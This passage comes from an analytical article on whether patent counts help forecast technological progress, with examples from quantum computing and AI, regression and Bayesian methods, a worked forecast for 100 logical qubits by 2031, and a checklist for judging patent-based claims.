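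All these estimates appeared in openly available papers. Some of the underlying methods may also be in patents, since the EPO and OECD found 410 international patent families on quantum algorithms alone. But a forecaster could not have inferred from a rise in that count that the required machine had become 20 times smaller, which readers of the papers knew on the day they came out.

### What secrecy orders keep out of the record

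A few inventions are missing from the patent record because governments keep them secret. The United States has had a system of secrecy orders since 1951. The patent office screens new applications and shows defence agencies those that might affect national security. If an agency decides that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent, and the inventor may not seek patents abroad without permission. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly.

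About 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years, and the published totals are not broken down by technology. Even if one in ten concerned quantum technologies, which is probably far too high, the 600 hidden applications would equal only about 9 percent of the 6,443 US quantum families that the EPO and OECD found. Secrecy orders are therefore unlikely to distort the growth rate much.

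Secrecy orders could matter more for code-breaking, where a single hidden method might change a forecast. The orders apply only to inventions that someone tries to patent, and a government laboratory can choose not to apply for a patent. Private companies can also withhold findings. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their recent findings on weaknesses in cryptography.

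### How far the problems in AI apply here

The biggest problem with applying the method to AI was that the makers of the best models filed few patents, but quantum companies do file them. Google ranks third in quantum computing with 167 international patent families, and Quantinuum ranks tenth with 69. Quantinuum grew out of a division of Honeywell, so some of its early patents may be under Honeywell's name. The 20 largest filers don't include Atom Computing or Infleqtion, but they do include the owners of the two best logical memories.

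Hardware is also easier to patent. Patent offices readily accept a new ion trap or superconducting circuit because it is a physical device, while a quantum algorithm can face the same objections as other mathematical methods. Patent records should therefore be more complete for hardware than for the methods that reduced the encryption estimates.

Companies can keep quantum hardware secret more easily than one might expect of a physical technology, because many customers use the computers over the internet and rivals can't take apart a machine that stays with its owner. However, about a third of the references in quantum patents are to scientific papers and similar sources, roughly twice the share in computer technology. Much of the science is therefore public before the patents that build on it, and papers may give earlier notice of a change of direction than patents do.

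Until recently, quantum computers could not improve just by getting larger, as AI models can, because adding qubits mostly added errors. Several machines have now crossed the error-correction threshold, so some future gains will come from size. Going from 98 qubits to 30,000 will still take new lasers, wiring, refrigerators and control electronics. Many of these may be patentable, but a search for quantum terms could miss the patents because the makers also sell to other industries. The number of quantum patents could then flatten while the machines improve, as the number of solar patents did when production grew.

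Quantum computers are slow to build, which should leave more time for related patent applications to be published before a machine is finished. Quantinuum expects its next major machine, Apollo, by 2029, so a patent application it filed in 2025 for a component would normally be public well before then. Methods change faster than hardware. Quantinuum's tenfold gain between September and October 2026 came from switching the same computer to another error-correcting code, which was already well known. If the company filed an application on that work in October, the application would normally stay unpublished until April 2028.

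## Combining patents with other evidence in a forecast

Patents gave years of notice that work on quantum hardware was growing, but almost no notice that language models were about to take off. The weight patents deserve depends mostly on the question, so a forecaster should set that weight before looking at any counts.

| Forecast question | Value of patents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much research is under way? | High | Counts follow R&D spending, at least over five years or more |
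| Which companies are entering? | Moderate | D-Wave's filings came before its first sale, but DeepSeek filed nothing |
| Where will companies apply the technology? | Moderate | Filings showed power companies adapting AI to their grids |
| Which country is ahead? | Moderate for research volume, low otherwise | The ranking changes with the unit |
| How well will the technology perform? | Low | Scale, data and unpatented methods can produce most of the gains |
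| When will a milestone arrive? | Very low | The lead in quantum computing ranged from under three years to almost ten |

A company's early patents give some indication of its later research. *Citations or dollars?* (Xu, Mariani and colleagues, 2024) tracked 7,440 publicly listed firms and valued their patents by later citations and by the share-price movement when each patent was announced. Firms whose early patents moved the share price most went on to produce more valuable and more cited patents, while early citations predicted only later citations. The share-price measure is available within days, but only for listed firms, and most entrants to a young field are private.

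Trademarks add evidence about applications, because companies register them when they bring a product to market. In *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data*, Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues (2026) searched the trademarks of Italian firms for descriptions that mention AI. The firms they found outnumbered those with AI patents, and more of them were in services.

Claims about which country leads in AI patents often leave out how many patents each country grants in total. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) reports that China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197. But AI made up a similar share of all patents granted in each country, at 20.5 percent in China and 21.2 percent in the United States. China's lead of almost four to one in AI patents is about the same as its lead in patents overall, so it is not evidence of a special strength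 in AI.

### Testing whether patents add anything

A forecaster should use patents to predict capability only if they improve on a forecast from the technology's own past. The test compares two equations:

*without patents: g(next year) = a + b·g(this year) + error*

*with patents: g(next year) = a + b·g(this year) + c·f(two years ago) + error*

Here g is the yearly growth in performance, f is the yearly growth in patent filings, and the forecaster estimates a, b and c from the data. The patent term has a two-year lag because 2024 is the last priority year that is fully public at the end of 2026.

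With 20 years of data, the forecaster can estimate both equations on the first 12 years and predict year 13, then add year 13 and predict year 14, and so on through year 20. This gives eight out-of-sample predictions from each equation.

*gain = 1 − (average error with patents ÷ average error without)*

If the average forecast error is 10 points without patents and 9 with them, adding patents reduces the error by 10 percent. The forecaster must set the patent search, the unit and the delay before looking at the held-back years.

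*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) presents a benchmark that forecasts a technology's unit cost from its past costs, and tests it on many technologies. The researchers thought that patent or R&D data would probably improve the benchmark, but did not check. None of the studies discussed here tests whether adding patent data improves forecasts of measured capability, though several come close.

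*SignalAudit-QD* (Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that forecast US Google search interest in 20 AI terms one month ahead. One used each term's search history, and the other also used the monthly volume of US patent documents in eight branches of AI. Over 48 held-back months from 2020 to 2023, adding patents made no detectable difference. It raised the average error by 0.0012 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.036 to +0.039. The test detected only the strongest of the artificial signals planted in the data, so it could have missed a small benefit. The study also forecast public interest in AI, not capability, and public interest probably responds more to product launches than to patents.

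Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, tested whether the number of AI preprints, rather than patents, helps to predict the computing power used to train the largest models. The paper found no statistically significant effect for any of eight topics, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.81. It used a Granger test, which checks whether c differs from zero but does not test predictions on held-out data.

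*Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) used the links between technologies to forecast how many patents each would produce. Its forecasts beat a standard time-series model for 63 percent of technologies, and the gain was statistically significant for 41 percent. The method might help fill in the missing recent years of a patent series, but it does not predict performance.

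Ye, Xu and colleagues (*Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data*, 2022) scored countries by how many others cite their patents and how widely cited those others are. They combined the score with income per person and forecast each country's income from what had happened to countries with similar scores and incomes. Their errors were about 35 percent lower than the International Monetary Fund's. But a similar method based on export data did almost as well, so patents added little information beyond what export data already provided.

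*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a model that used data other than patents to forecast the capability of passenger aircraft together with that of the turbofan engines that power them. The researchers fitted it to data from 1960 to 1998, and it forecast later years more accurately than the other models. Measured progress in a key component may be a better early sign of capability than the number of patents on it.

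### Why short, rising series mislead

Many studies report how closely patents fit past data but don't test the fit on held-back data. If performance and filings both grow every year, the fit will be close whether or not the two are connected.

*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020) compared battery prices from 1992 to 2016 with several possible causes. The running total of patents fitted best, and each doubling of it went with a 40 percent fall in price. The calendar year and the running total of batteries sold also fitted well, while annual patent filings fitted less well. The paper notes that running totals already reflect the passage of time. Anything else that accumulated steadily over those years would have fitted too.

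A link between patents and falling costs can disappear when another variable is added. Odam and de Vries (2019), in *Innovation Modelling and Multi-Factor Learning in Wind Energy Technology*, studied wind power costs in Denmark, Germany, Spain and the UK, with 10 to 14 years of data for each. At first, a doubling of a country's stock of wind patents was associated with a statistically significant 8.8 percent fall in cost. When they added average turbine size, the figure dropped to 2.1 percent and was no longer significant. Turbines had grown along with the patent stock, so the data could not separate the two effects. Their tests also could not rule out that costs and installed capacity were both drifting at random from year to year, and regressions on two such series often find links that do not exist.

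Using growth rates removes much of this problem but leaves very little data. Twelve years of performance data give 11 growth rates and 10 pairs of consecutive growth rates. If the forecaster holds back four pairs, only six remain to estimate three numbers, and one unusual year can determine the result.

Trying many versions of a test makes a false positive even more likely. An analyst who tests every combination of four patent searches, three delays and two performance measures has run 24 tests. If the tests are independent and patents have no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71 percent.

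Growth curves carry a similar risk. *Beyond S-curves* compares them with a simple time-series model for forecasting preprint counts in 148 subject categories. The two had similar errors for most subjects, but the growth curve's errors were about 100 times larger for a few emerging ones.

Another check is to replace past patents with future ones. If next year's filings explain this year's performance as well as earlier filings do, patents probably follow progress. *Technological Fitness and Regional Growth in Japan* (2026) applies this check to a score for each region's technological sophistication. The score from five years earlier predicted economic growth, but later scores did not. It would be harder to tell this way whether patents lead or follow R&D spending. *Has EU accession boosted patents performance in the EU-13?* (2022) cites a study of Spanish manufacturers in which each helped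 to predict the other.

### Patents beside other indicators

| Indicator | Usual delay | Coverage | How its sources can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 18 months | Inventions that owners choose to protect | Filing in bulk |
| Papers and preprints | Days for preprints, months for journals | Open research, little secret work | Splitting results into several papers |
| Investment | Days to months | Start-ups and listed firms, few internal budgets | Announcing pledges as if they were spending |
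| Job advertisements | Days | Firms that recruit publicly | Advertising jobs they do not fill |
| Computing power | Until a model's release, or later | Mainly AI | Withholding figures, so outsiders must estimate |
| Measured performance | Days to weeks | Only what someone tests | Training a system on the test |

Measured performance is the best starting point because it needs no assumption about what leads to capability. But some technologies have no such record. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) forecast costs from production for about 50 technologies but left out DNA sequencing for lack of production figures. Computing power is especially useful for AI, where larger training runs have improved models directly. It is also harder to fake than a patent count because someone has to buy the chips.

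Investment can rise after the technical advance it is supposed to predict. DeepTech reports that funding for quantum technology fell to $1.83 billion in 2023, the year before Google's Willow chip, and reached $10.9 billion in 2025, the year after.

Papers usually appear before patents. *Beyond S-curves* cites a 2015 study by Segev, Jung and Choi that identified trends in scientific papers four to five years earlier than in patents, and nine years earlier than in web searches and news. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) found that the recent AI surge began earlier in preprints than in patents. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) found that papers on responsible AI took more than eight years on average to be cited in a patent, far longer than they took to reach public code repositories.

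Bin Ramli reports the opposite, with patents ahead of preprints by 2.5 to 8 years, but that result is probably an artifact of the sample. The preprint count jumps in 2026, when the source database was updated, while the patent data end in 2025. The patent data also cover only about 40 quarters, so shifting them by 8 years (32 quarters) leaves very few quarters to compare.

### How far a surge should move a forecast

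Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It multiplies the odds of success, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, by a ratio:

*odds after = odds before × (share of successes with a surge ÷ share of failures with a surge)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 30 percent chance within five years, and that patent surges come before 60 percent of successes and 45 percent of failures. The prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. A surge multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.60 ÷ 0.45 = 1.33, which gives odds of 0.57, or a probability of 36 percent. If no surge appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.55 = 0.73 and the probability drops to 24 percent.

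| Successes with a surge | Failures with a surge | Ratio | Probability after a surge | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 60 percent | 45 percent | 1.33 | 36 percent | 24 percent |
| 60 percent | 30 percent | 2 | 46 percent | 20 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 4 | 63 percent | 10 percent |

The share of failures matters as much as the share of successes, but hardly anyone has measured it. Until someone does, a ratio much above 1.5 is hard to justify.

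### A worked example: 100 logical qubits by 2031

The question is whether, by the end of 2031, any team will publish a calculation that uses at least 100 logical qubits with at most one error per million two-qubit logical operations. Because this is a question about when a capability will arrive, patents should play only a small part in the forecast. The probabilities below are judgements, chosen to show the method.

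*Performance.* Quantinuum's Helios makes about seven such errors per 100,000 operations, so the error rate must fall 70-fold. If each step up in code distance cuts errors 12-fold, as it did for stored information, two steps are enough, from distance 7 to 9 and then to 11. In Helios's code, a logical qubit at distance 11 needs 91 physical qubits, so 100 logical qubits need 9,100, which is 93 times as many as Helios has.

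The largest chips grew from 53 qubits in October 2019 to 1,121 in December 2023, doubling about every 11 months. Quantinuum launched Helios in November 2025, and at that pace its successors would reach 9,100 qubits around the start of 2032, which is the deadline. Growth could be slower, since DeepTech notes that IBM followed its 1,121-qubit chip with chips of 133 and 120 qubits designed for better quality. It could also be faster, or denser codes could reduce the number of qubits needed. The trend implies roughly a 50 percent chance of a large enough machine by the deadline, but a team must also reach the required error rate and publish a calculation in time, so a starting probability of 35 percent seems reasonable.

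The patent search should cover quantum computing only, because communication patents would dominate the total. European applications rose 38 percent in 2025, after growing about 14 percent a year since 2020, which counts as a surge. The European Patent Office counts applications as they arrive, so truncation does not affect the figure. Patent-based estimates of speed and maturity add nothing here, because the improvement-rate equation is too imprecise and a series that is still accelerating cannot be used to estimate its ceiling.

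Fujitsu's rise to largest applicant suggests that one company may account for part of the surge. Suppose a single company's campaign creates a surge in a fifth of the cases that would not otherwise have one. The share with a surge then rises from 60 to 68 percent for successes and from 45 to 56 percent for failures. The ratio between them falls from 1.33 to 1.21, so a surge is weaker evidence of success.

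Quantum computing companies raised $8.43 billion in 2025, which matters because a 9,100-qubit machine will be expensive. If such a jump in funding comes before 65 percent of successes and 50 percent of failures, its likelihood ratio is 1.3. The same money also pays for some of the patents, so the forecaster should not count both in full. To count half of the patent evidence, the forecaster replaces its likelihood ratio of 1.21 with the square root, 1.1.

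| Step | Ratio applied | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trend | None | 35 percent |
| Funding | 1.3 | 41 percent |
| Patent surge at face value | 1.33 | 48 percent |
| Corrected for one company's filings | 1.21 instead of 1.33 | 46 percent |
| Corrected for overlap with funding | 1.1 instead of 1.21 | 44 percent |

The final forecast is 44 percent, of which patents account for about three points. The starting estimate matters far more. Starting from 25 percent, the same steps give 32 percent, and starting from 45 percent, they give 54 percent. The forecaster should therefore spend most of the time on the performance record.

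### A checklist for other people's claims

The questions in this table apply to any claim based on patents. The answers are for a heading that translates as "China leads in quantum patents and communication research", from DeepTech's article on the 2026 MIT quantum report. The heading's claim about patents is based on China's four-to-one lead over the United States in filings for 2025.

| Question | Answer for this heading |
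|---|---|
| What is the claim about? | Research volume, though readers may take it as a lead in technology |
| What did the analysts count? | Almost certainly filings at each patent office, so one invention can count several times |
| How did they find the patents? | Probably by keyword, as in the 2025 edition, whose list included some very broad terms |
| When did the research happen? | Probably 2023–24 for most of it, if 2025 is the year of publication |
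| Could one owner or a policy explain the result? | Not one owner, since Origin Quantum, IBM and the Chinese Academy of Sciences lead the list, but subsidies may have helped |
| Is the lead larger than in other fields? | The article makes no comparison |
| Did anyone test the link to performance on held-back data? | No |
| Does other evidence agree? | Yes for communication, no for computing |

China published 35.8 percent of the world's papers on quantum communication in 2021–25, compared with 12.2 percent for the United States. It also published 34.3 percent of the most cited 10 percent of these papers, about twice the US share.

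The United States and China published almost the same number of quantum computing papers, but the United States had 31.2 percent of the most cited tenth and China had 16.5 percent. US companies also made 23 of the 56 quantum processors on sale in August 2026, and Chinese companies made 6. DeepTech warns that patent numbers do not directly show technological leadership, and in the rest of its heading it credits the United States with more influential computing research. The four-to-one patent ratio misleads only when someone quotes it alone as a sign of which country will build the better computer.
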